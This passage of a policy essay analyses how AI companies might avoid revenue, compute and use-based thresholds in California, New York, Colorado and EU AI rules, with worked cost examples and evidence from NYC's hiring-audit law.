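A developer could try to keep its revenue just below the $500 million line, but this would rarely pay. Suppose the heavier duties cost $14 million a year and the developer earns 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Staying below the line then makes sense only if the developer gives up less than $35 million in sales. A mature company that expects revenue of $520 million might do it. A developer with $500 million in revenue that would otherwise triple it the next year would give up $1 billion in sales, and $400 million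 in profit, to save $14 million.

A developer can avoid the duties for a year more cheaply by delaying a sale. Since the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a developer heading for $505 million could move a one-off sale of $10 million from December to January. The test also delays the full duties for fast-growing developers that do nothing to avoid the law. One that passes $500 million in early 2027 will have only the lighter duties until 2028.

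Companies can also split into smaller firms, and French evidence suggests that some do. Most of the French duties apply to each firm separately, so a group can own two firms with 25 employees each and avoid them. Garicano and colleagues found that the break at 50 employees was weaker when they added up all the subsidiaries in a group, as one would expect if some groups had split. But independent firms also clustered at 49 employees. After a split, each firm needs its own accounts and must show that it runs itself, and the owner loses some control.

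The state laws add up the revenue of companies under common control, which removes most of the reward for splitting up a firm. The table uses a hypothetical software group with $800 million in revenue, including $50 million from a laboratory that trains models above the compute threshold.

| Arrangement | Revenue that counts | Does the laboratory have the heavier duties? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory is a department of the group | $800 million | Yes |
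| The laboratory becomes a subsidiary | $800 million | Yes |
| The owners split the group into two companies and keep both | $800 million | Yes |
| The group sells control of the laboratory to its staff | $50 million | No |
| The independent laboratory then licenses its models to the group for $100 million a year | $150 million | No |

In the last arrangement, the group may earn hundreds of millions of dollars from products built on the models, but it has no frontier duties for them because the laboratory trains them. The laboratory has too little revenue to fall in the heavier tier. Unless regulators counted the group's support as revenue, the group could even provide the laboratory with more than $500 million without lifting it over the revenue threshold, by buying a minority stake or supplying cheap computing power.

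Much would then depend on what counts as control. Ewens and colleagues quote American securities rules, which count anyone who controls a company, directly or through intermediaries, as its affiliate. A partner that provides most of a laboratory's money and computing power might control it in practice, even with a minority of the shares.

A corporate group would rarely give up control of a valuable laboratory just to save $14 million a year. Licensing deals matter more when companies have other reasons to make them, because they then get the exemption at no extra cost. The losers are the people the safety framework would have protected and the competitors that kept training and sales in one company and so pay the full cost.

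Counting affiliates' revenue also puts some small laboratories in the heavier tier. An independent laboratory with $50 million in revenue would move into that tier if a company with $1 billion in revenue bought control of it. The parent could afford to comply, but it would probably offer slightly less for the laboratory, whose founders and investors would then bear some of the cost.

### Is revenue the right test?

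The venture firm a16z would rather AI regulation use a revenue threshold than one based on how a developer builds its model. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) gives the firm's argument that start-ups spend heavily on training long before they have customers, so a threshold based on compute or training cost treats them like large companies. Training costs are also hard to assign when developers build on each other's work. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run for one of DeepSeek's models, which combined an open-weight model from Meta with DeepSeek's own research, probably cost less than $1,000, but that the figure would be close to $1 billion if it included all of both companies' related research. Revenue is easier to measure, and companies with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

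a16z gains from rules that spare the companies it invests in. It has also conceded a weakness in the $500 million threshold, since one company with a small staff reached that annual rate of sales after about 15 months. Appenzeller and Perault say a Texas proposal's $100 billion threshold would still separate start-ups from large companies, and they object to a Colorado proposal's $5 million threshold. A $100 billion threshold would apply the duties only to a few of the world's largest companies, and the public would still bear the safety risks of everyone else's models.

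The main objection to exempting small developers is that a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told legislators that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The groups' members also have a commercial interest in this position, since a rule based on model risk would apply to their smaller competitors. But the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after vetoing an earlier bill also warned that tests based on a developer's size could overlook important developers while catching large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Anthropic, which supported the bill, defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

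Revenue is also a poor guide to what an investor-funded company can afford. For a laboratory that has raised $2 billion and earns $20 million a year, a $1.4 million compliance bill would be 7% of revenue but only 0.07% of the money raised. A test based on company-wide spending would treat this laboratory as large.

The state laws partly answer the objection by using two thresholds. If the laboratory trained a model above the compute threshold, it would still have the lighter duties but would not need a safety framework. The California bill requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can do so.

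## Can a developer arrange its training to stay under a compute threshold?

A developer decides how much computing power to use before it starts training, so it can plan around a compute threshold more easily than it can hold down its revenue. Whether it would want to depends on how far above the threshold it had meant to go. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that link training compute to a model's test loss, a measure of its errors on data it has not seen. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a formula in which test loss is proportional to

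compute^(−0.15)

Cutting a planned training run from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to the state laws' threshold of 10^26 would raise the model's loss by about 1.4%. Pistillo and Villalobos treat 2% as the smallest change researchers can reliably detect, so the developer would lose almost no performance. Cutting a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP to the threshold would raise the loss by 11%, and cutting one of 5 × 10^26 would raise it by 27%. Increases that large would leave a company competing to build the best model well behind.

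That company might instead try to get the quality of a larger run without the extra compute counting toward the threshold. Whether this works depends on what each law counts.

### What each law counts

California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts the compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP.

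Splitting training into stages therefore doesn't keep a company under the threshold if it carries out every stage itself. If it plans a base run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP followed by 5 × 10^25 of later training, it has duties from the start of the base run. If it decides on the later training only afterwards, its duties start then. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, used the same 10^26 threshold but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

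Pistillo and Villalobos would count later training only when it uses more than 15% of the base run's compute. They derive this figure from the same scaling law, under which lowering the loss by 2% takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144), which they round up. Their rule would exempt nearly all fine-tuning, which they put at less than 1% of the base run's compute. It would also spare regulators from tracking the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the website Hugging Face. But they cite work in which some kinds of fine-tuning greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, and the 15% rule would exempt that fine-tuning too.

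Pistillo and Villalobos object to counting all fine-tuning, partly because the total would then include training that makes a model follow human preferences. California's definition does count this training. A developer whose base run ended at 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold with 1% more training, so it would have a reason to do less fine-tuning. If it skipped training that made the model safer, its users would bear some of the burden of the rule.

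The EU AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model. An explanatory note in the Act includes pre-training (the large base run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in that total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as work on the same model. A provider must estimate the total before that run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep checking the total. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

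Treating later training as work on the same model may also reward companies for building on old models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer that kept improving an older base model could argue that the 2027 deadline still applied, while a competitor that started a new base run would have to comply immediately.

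### When two firms train one model

The count is less certain when the training is split between companies. Suppose one company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and an unrelated company obtains the weights and adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company used more than 10^26.

SB 53 can be read in two ways when two companies split a model's training. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used" enough compute to meet the definition. If each company counts only its own compute, neither qualifies. But the compute definition includes the "original training run" and doesn't explicitly require the same company to have carried it out. If the count covers all the compute used to train the model, the second company is a frontier developer. New York copied California's wording, so the same question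 arises there.

| Arrangement | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| One company does all the training | The company has duties | The company has duties |
| Two unrelated companies, each counting only its own compute | Neither has duties | Both have duties |
| Two unrelated companies, counting all the compute in the model | Only the second has duties | Both have duties |

The EU result assumes that both companies sell their models in the EU. The base model is above 10^25 FLOP by itself, so its provider has systemic-risk duties. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The second company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well over a third of the original 6 × 10^25, so it counts as a provider. Because the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes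 that the modified one does too.

Counting only a company's own compute fits the phrase "has used" more naturally. It also avoids treating any hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model as a frontier developer. But it could let two companies together produce the kind of model the law regulates without either having any duties. New York's law doesn't apply to companies that only use or build on others' models, but that doesn't settle whether it applies to a company that trains such a model further.

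The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned together to split the training might count as one developer. California's definitions contain no such phrase. In the EU, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and sells it is the provider, and a consortium's provider is usually its coordinator.

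The remaining gap in the state laws mostly concerns companies that have no agreement with each other. For example, a start-up may download another company's open-weight model and train it further, though neither company has arranged anything to escape the law.

How the law counts compute also affects the price of base models. If the base run's compute counts toward the second company's total, buying a base model trained with 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP brings that company close to the threshold. Buyers might offer less for such a model or choose a smaller one, and its developer would then bear part of the cost of duties that don't apply to it.

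If both stages were ten times smaller, the split would be near the EU's own threshold, with a base run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and another 5 × 10^24 added by the second company. The addition would still be more than a third of the base run, so the second company would be the provider of the modified model. The Act counts the compute used to train the model, whoever used it, so the total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would probably exceed the threshold.

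The one-third test leaves a small gap. If the base run used just under 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company added just under a third as much, the finished model would have taken about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and neither company would automatically have systemic-risk duties. But the one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk below the compute threshold.

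A base model's developer may also keep its compute figure secret. If the second company doesn't know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a base model below 10^25 FLOP, this is a third of 10^23, the level at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose. A company modifying the 6 × 10^24 model would then become a provider after adding about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 0.6% of the real base compute. The first developer's secrecy would put a regulatory burden on its customer, though for an ordinary general-purpose model the customer would have to document only its own changes.

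### Getting a better model from the same count

Three techniques can improve a model without adding much to its official compute total. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute each one saves and propose a way to adjust the total.

| Technique | Training compute saved | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation and similar reuse of a trained model | Up to about 90% | Cover the new model whenever the model it learned from is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
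| Expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one | 20% to 76% | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the US and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| Using more compute for each answer | About 99%, if each answer uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute | Convert the extra compute into its training equivalent and add it to the count |

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the student took 8 × 10^24. California's law doesn't mention distillation, and the student is a new model, not obviously a modification of the teacher, so the teacher's compute probably doesn't count towards the student's total. A company that trained both is a frontier developer because of the teacher, even if it never releases the teacher. But it may not have to publish a transparency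 report for the student, which might be the model most of its customers use. A competitor that trained only the student, using answers it bought from the teacher's developer, would have no frontier duties.

The second case shifts the burden between companies. The teacher's developer pays for the safety work, while a competitor can sell a cheaper model partly derived from the teacher without paying for that work. Like other competitors that a rule doesn't cover, this one makes it harder for the teacher's developer to raise its prices, so the developer's owners bear more of the cost.

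The New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if training it cost more than $5 million in compute. At the 2023 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the student in the example would have cost $8 million to train, so the law would have covered it. The 2026 amendment repealed the article containing this rule, and its new definitions have no distillation clause. New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the amended act, but it probably cannot restore a clause that the legislature removed.

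The EU count is wider because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, such as the teacher's answers. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm article from Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines also count the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose. If the Commission applies the same approach to the systemic-risk threshold, the student in the example would be above it, even though its own training took less than 10^25 FLOP.

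The estimate that distillation saves up to 90% of training compute is best read as an upper limit. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Several of their other examples show that a distilled model was smaller than the model it learned from (7.5 times smaller, for TinyBERT), but not that it was equally capable. Lowering the threshold tenfold for every distilled model would therefore treat many of them as more capable than they are.

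Both of the proposed rules for distillation could also burden very small developers. Pistillo and Villalobos note that six people built Orca, a model that learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. If a rule covered every model distilled from a teacher above the threshold, such a team could have the same basic duties as the teacher's developer. New York's $5 million floor would have exempted the cheapest projects.

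A developer can also expand a trained model by adding new, untrained parts. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because some of it already works. If the same developer trains the smaller model and expands it, SB 53 and the EU Act count the compute used for both steps, but neither law adjusts for the compute saved. Estimates of the savings come largely from experiments on small, older language models such as BERT and GPT-2, so they may not hold for models near the thresholds. A threshold that depended on the technique would also require regulators to check how a developer built its model and settle disputes about how much compute it saved.

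A developer can reduce training compute the most by using more compute for each answer, for example by having a model work through a problem at length or generate many answers and choose the best. In mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more compute per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

None of the laws counts inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the EU Act, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary code as "silent" on inference. The California and New York definitions don't mention it either.

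Pistillo and Villalobos propose a rule under which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as one trained with 10^26 if it used 1,000 times the normal compute per answer. This would be awkward to apply because the same model can answer one customer quickly and another after long reasoning, so a developer's duties might depend on a setting that its customers choose. They also warn that regulators would struggle to monitor mathematics and coding models, since hundreds of models have been trained with enough compute to reach a threshold by using more compute per answer.

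Using more compute per answer also affects who pays. Suppose a developer saves $50 million on training but then spends half a cent more on each answer. The extra cost equals the saving after 10 billion answers. Training is a fixed cost, while the total cost of answering grows with use. A developer that moved spending from training to answering to avoid a rule could therefore shift part of the cost to its customers, even though the cost of complying would have fallen mainly on its owners.

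### Has anyone done this to avoid a rule?

It is hard to tell when developers use these techniques to avoid a threshold, because they also have commercial reasons to use them. A distilled model is cheaper to run, and expanding an existing model saves money whether or not a threshold exists. OpenAI released its o1 models, which reason at length before answering, in 2024, before any of the state frontier laws took effect. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, thought that SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would not have covered o1-preview or o1-mini. That suggests a weakness in the bill, but it doesn't show that OpenAI designed the models to avoid it.

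The incentive to avoid the state thresholds is probably strongest for large companies that don't specialise in AI. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that crosses the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes on only the lighter duties, which are cheap. A leading developer may face the heavier duties, but it wants training runs far above the threshold. A software group with $800 million in revenue is already above the revenue threshold, so crossing the compute threshold would bring all the duties. If it planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the duties cost $14 million a year, it could avoid them by cutting the run by about 9%, which would raise test loss by 1.4%.

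A cluster of models just below a threshold, like the cluster of French firms with 49 employees, would be one sign of avoidance. To rule out other explanations, researchers would need to find that the cluster appeared after the law was announced and only among developers the law covered. They could use the difference between the EU and US thresholds to test this. If developers that sell only in the United States also clustered below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the EU law would be an unlikely cause.

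There may be too few models for this test. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, around 20 known models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and none exceeded 10^26. Developers often don't publish their compute, and outside estimates may be too rough to distinguish 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP from 1.1 × 10^26. The EU's notification rule doesn't supply the missing figures, because providers have to notify the Commission only about models above the threshold. Regulators would also need figures from developers of models just below it.

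Evidence about individual decisions might be more useful. A company that stops a training run early after paying for the computing power, or pays a partner more to finish a model than it would have spent doing the work itself, must have expected to recover the loss in some other way. Internal planning documents could show whether the company was trying to avoid the rule. A commercial motive is more likely if it made the same change to its smaller models, which are nowhere near a threshold.

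### Will compute thresholds last?

In his 2024 article, Ball argued that compute thresholds would fail because legislators could not set one at the right level for long. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies. Legislators could raise it to spare them, but developers also learn to use compute more efficiently, so a small model soon matches the capabilities that once required a large one. Ball's example was GPT-4, released in March 2023, which by his account had 1.8 trillion parameters. Within 18 months, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

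Ball considered thresholds adequate for getting the few largest developers to talk to the government, but objected to using them for rules that impose lasting costs. The final version of SB 1047 also required a training cost of more than $100 million, so that the compute needed to trigger the bill would have risen as prices fell. SB 53 has no cost test and relies on its revenue threshold to keep smaller companies out of the tier with heavier requirements.

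*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Pistillo also co-wrote, defends thresholds as a first filter that triggers closer examination. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Few small companies or universities can afford very large runs, so most of them fall below the threshold. The article accepts that compute is an imprecise measure of danger and that legislators will need to update the threshold.

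The same article cites estimates that better algorithms contribute as much as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with a tenth of the compute about two and a half years later. If SB 53's threshold was right when the law took effect in January 2026, by about mid-2028 it would exclude equally capable models trained with 10^25 FLOP. But the newest models would probably stay above the threshold. Compute used to train notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, although chip supply and cost could slow that growth.

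Whether this counts as failure depends on the threshold's purpose. If the goal is to examine each new generation of the most advanced models, the threshold can keep working for years. If the goal is to catch every model able to help someone build a biological weapon, it becomes less effective as that ability requires less compute, because such a model is no less dangerous to the public when better models exist. The case for the threshold is that early scrutiny of the largest models may give developers and governments time to prepare safeguards before others can build equally capable ones. Those safeguards would have to work even against developers that have no duties under the law.

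Ball's final concern was that developers could evade the threshold by spreading large runs over many sites to hide them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, share some of this concern but expect the amount of compute to remain important, because training in several places doesn't reduce how much a developer needs. Ansari summarises a stronger objection from the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable. Ansari concludes that thresholds still help identify potentially capable models, but that separate rules are needed for what happens after training.

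The EU treats its compute threshold as a first filter, so a developer that keeps its training compute just under the threshold cannot be sure of escaping the duties. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, which should become easier for an older model as newer ones improve. The provider must supply the evidence, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and safeguards it has added don't count as grounds for an exemption. The California and New York definitions have no equivalent of designation, so a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP has no frontier duties, however capable its models are.

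## Can a company redesign its product or contracts to escape a rule on use?

A hiring tool comes under the EU's high-risk rules because of what it does, no matter how little compute its developer used to train it. The developer can't escape those rules by changing the training, but it can change how the tool fits into an employer's decision, what it calls the product, or which company the contract makes responsible.

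In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) catalogue ways companies can avoid obligations under the EU AI Act. They include only conduct that obeys the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and saves the company money, and they sort it into three tiers by how much of the Act still applies. A company avoids the whole Act if it puts its system outside the Act's scope. It avoids some or all duties if it qualifies for an exemption. If it can do neither, it can try to get its system into a category with lighter duties.

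Yew and colleagues found little documented use of these moves so far, which is unsurprising for high-risk systems because the duties don't start until December 2027. They argue mostly from older cases in other fields. They report that when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that were not legally "genetically modified". Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to be classed in the US as a light truck, which faced easier environmental rules. They also describe Chrysler importing vehicles as passenger cars and then tearing out the rear seats to avoid a tax on trucks, though Ford's Transit Connect vans are the better-known example. If carmakers will redesign a vehicle to change its legal category, software companies will probably consider changing a label, which costs less. We can't tell from the older cases how often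 regulators will accept the new label.

### A person who only approves

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could put a person between the system and the decision, then argue that the system merely advises and has no real autonomy. For example, a lender's software might recommend rejecting an applicant, and an employee might click to confirm. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the applicant would face much the same risk of a wrongful rejection as if the software had decided alone.

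Suppose the lender receives 30,000 applications a year and pays its reviewers $40 an hour. If they spend one minute on each application and approve whatever the software recommends, the work takes 500 hours and costs $20,000. If they read each file properly for 20 minutes, it takes 10,000 hours and costs $400,000. The lender saves $380,000 a year with the one-minute review, and the burden falls on the people it wrongly rejects.

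The argument that a system falls outside the EU Act if it only makes recommendations to a human reviewer looks weak. The Act's definition of an AI system lists recommendations among the outputs, and a system with low autonomy still has some autonomy. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having a human reviewer can hardly remove a system from its scope. Yew and colleagues nevertheless want lawmakers to settle the point explicitly. They raise a similar concern about ordinary software placed on top of AI, such as a keyword search through entries that an AI model wrote in advance.

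### Research and open-source labels

The Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, and it doesn't require the company to publish anything. Yew and colleagues worry that a company could run a project as research while knowing that some of its data or models might later end up in products. The duties would apply once the company sold a product openly, but by then it might have hired the best researchers and patented the results.

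An open-source label would not help the maker of a hiring tool, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. The label is more useful to the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model, who can skip some of the required documentation. Yew and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define a free and open-source licence precisely. A developer might claim the exemption while withholding important details, or release a model that few others can afford to run. Companies building on that model would then have to find its limits themselves.

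Past attempts to avoid a rule by calling an activity research have had mixed results. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under the research exemption in international whaling rules. In American patent cases, defendants whose projects earned money have claimed an experimental-use defence and lost. Japan issued its own research permits, whereas judges decided the patent cases, so a research label helps a company much more if it can approve the label itself.

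### A school tool sold as a general assistant

Education is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so a company that sells software for grading exams will have the full set of high-risk duties. Yew and colleagues suggest that the company could present the same product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. It would then claim the lighter duties for general-purpose models, which are even lighter if training took less than 10^25 FLOP.

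They think companies may already be avoiding rules on use this way, because some describe their AI as general-purpose and also sell it to schools. That is weak evidence of avoidance, since many chatbots really are general-purpose.

The duties might also move to the school. Under the Act, an organisation takes over the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A school that used a general assistant to grade exams could become responsible for documenting and testing a system it didn't build. The developer therefore has a reason to describe the intended purpose narrowly. Yew and colleagues compare this with Microsoft's argument under European privacy law that a school, not Microsoft, had to inform students about their data.

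Buyers have a similar incentive to avoid the provider's role, because an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes over the provider's duties. A buyer might therefore change the system's behaviour with written instructions instead of retraining it, even if the effect on students or job applicants is the same.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, provides evidence of how companies respond to a rule on use. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard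 a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether any of these descriptions fits. If an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, the tool needs an audit. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for the work sample, the tool no longer needs one, although the score will still determine the outcome in many close cases.

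For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents about four months after enforcement began. The students searched as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, the numbers were 14 and 12. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell University graduates, so compliance may have differed in other parts of the job market.

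These low numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later search, found more audits, with 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, while more than 98% used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The law doesn't cover all of that software, so the gap between the two figures overstates the number of missing audits.

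Some employers paid for an audit of a covered tool but declined to post it, according to auditors interviewed for a companion study. This is evasion, probably for financial reasons. Breaking the law costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published audit showing bias could help someone win a larger discrimination claim. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, although some auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level.

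The city agency responsible for the law did little to check compliance. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the agency, which relied on complaints to find violations. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so avoidance may become riskier for companies.

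Job applicants have therefore borne much of the law's hidden burden, because they face unaudited tools that the law was meant to expose. Some employers have instead stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer that replied to Wright and colleagues uses them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. In these cases people screen the applicants, and no law requires an employer to publish the screeners' biases.

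The law puts no duty on the companies that sell hiring tools, because the city has authority over local employers but not over developers based elsewhere. Even so, five vendors had published audits within a month of the law taking effect. An employer that needs an audit has a reason to choose a vendor that already has one, so part of the cost moved to companies that the law doesn't cover.

### Colorado's broader trigger

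The weighting trick would not work under a 2026 Colorado law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that affects the outcome of an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan, and is more than a trivial factor in it. Its examples include scoring and ranking people. The employer that gives the AI score 33% of the weight would therefore have the same duties as the one that gives it 40%. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

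The law also sets a standard for human review, which a rejected applicant can request. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not simply default to the system's output. The lender's one-minute approvals would fail that test. But the law requires such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a lender could still argue that 20 minutes per file costs too much.

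Vendors could also redesign their products. The law excludes tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review, so a vendor could replace the numerical score with a written summary that puts a candidate's weaknesses first. The attorney general, who enforces the law, would have to decide whether that summary was really a recommendation.

Calling a system research would help a company less in Colorado than in the EU. In Colorado, a company that builds a system solely for research avoids the developer's duties only if nobody uses the system for an important decision as part of that research. That test depends on what happens to people, which is harder to relabel than the purpose of a project.

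### Moving the duty by contract

A developer can also shift a duty to its customers. In Colorado, developers of covered tools must tell customers about the tools' intended uses, known limitations and training data, but only if they marketed, configured or sold the tools for important decisions. A chatbot company can avoid this duty by not advertising its chatbot for such decisions and by banning that use in its usage policy.

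If a landlord uses the chatbot to rank tenants despite the developer's policy against it, the landlord would probably still have to notify applicants, explain rejections and offer human review, but without documentation from the developer. The rejected tenant also learns less, because the law requires the landlord to pass on certain details about the system only as far as the developer has supplied them. The policy protects people if the developer enforces it by blocking requests to rank tenants, but otherwise it mainly moves the compliance cost to the landlord and the risk to the tenant.

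Shifting a duty through product design or contracts can put it on a company that doesn't know enough to carry it out. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains, users know how they will use a system but may not know how its model fails, and no company in the supply chain has complete information.

Who ends up paying depends on each company's bargaining power. Suppose a hiring tool is worth $50,000 a year more to an employer than screening by hand, and serving one more employer costs the developer nothing. The price divides that gain between them. Complying with a new duty then costs $10,000 a year if the employer does the work, or $2,000 if the developer does it, because the developer can reuse most of the work for other customers.

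| Who does the work | If the developer had been keeping 80% of the gain | If the developer had been keeping 20% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Developer loses $8,000, employer loses $2,000 | Developer loses $2,000, employer loses $8,000 |
| Developer | Developer loses $1,600, employer loses $400 | Developer loses $400, employer loses $1,600 |

In the first row, the gain falls from $50,000 to $40,000. A developer that keeps 80% of the gain must cut its price from $40,000 to $32,000, even though the contract assigns the work to the employer. The company with more bargaining power bears more of the cost because it was taking more of the gain. Both companies lose least if the developer does the work, so a developer with strong bargaining power should prefer to take on the duty and charge for it.

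That reasoning assumes the price adjusts. If a developer changes its usage policy during a fixed-price contract, the employer bears the whole $10,000 until renewal. The reasoning also fails when customers don't read the clause or expect to ignore the duty. An employer that thinks the city will never check has no reason to pay for an audit, and its vendor then has no reason to spend $2,000 on one.

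The people the tool screens are not parties to this agreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes more generally that contracts divide losses between provider and deployer and leave out the person harmed, and that any party that isn't liable tends to invest too little in preventing harm.

Colorado limits how companies can divide liability for AI discrimination by contract. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that developers and deployers are each responsible according to their relative fault in cases under the state's anti-discrimination law. Contract terms that make one company cover the other's own discrimination violations are void, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. If a court awards a rejected applicant $1 million and finds the developer 70% at fault, the developer owes $700,000 and cannot use the contract to recover it from the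 employer. It can still raise its prices for all employers to cover expected claims, but it would save money by making the tool less biased.

### When a weak rule makes the product less safe

A duty on only one company can also change how much the other spends on safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI system and a downstream company that adapts it. The developer first raises the system's safety from zero to a level d, at a cost of d². The downstream company then raises it to a final level s, at a cost of (s − d)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals s. If the two companies split revenue equally, their profits are

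developer's profit = s/2 − d²

downstream company's profit = s/2 − (s − d)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.50. If a regulator requires the downstream company to reach at least 0.49, safety falls. The developer spends nothing because it knows the downstream company must reach 0.49 regardless. The table applies the model's formulas to this rule and two others, with the equal split held fixed.

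| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
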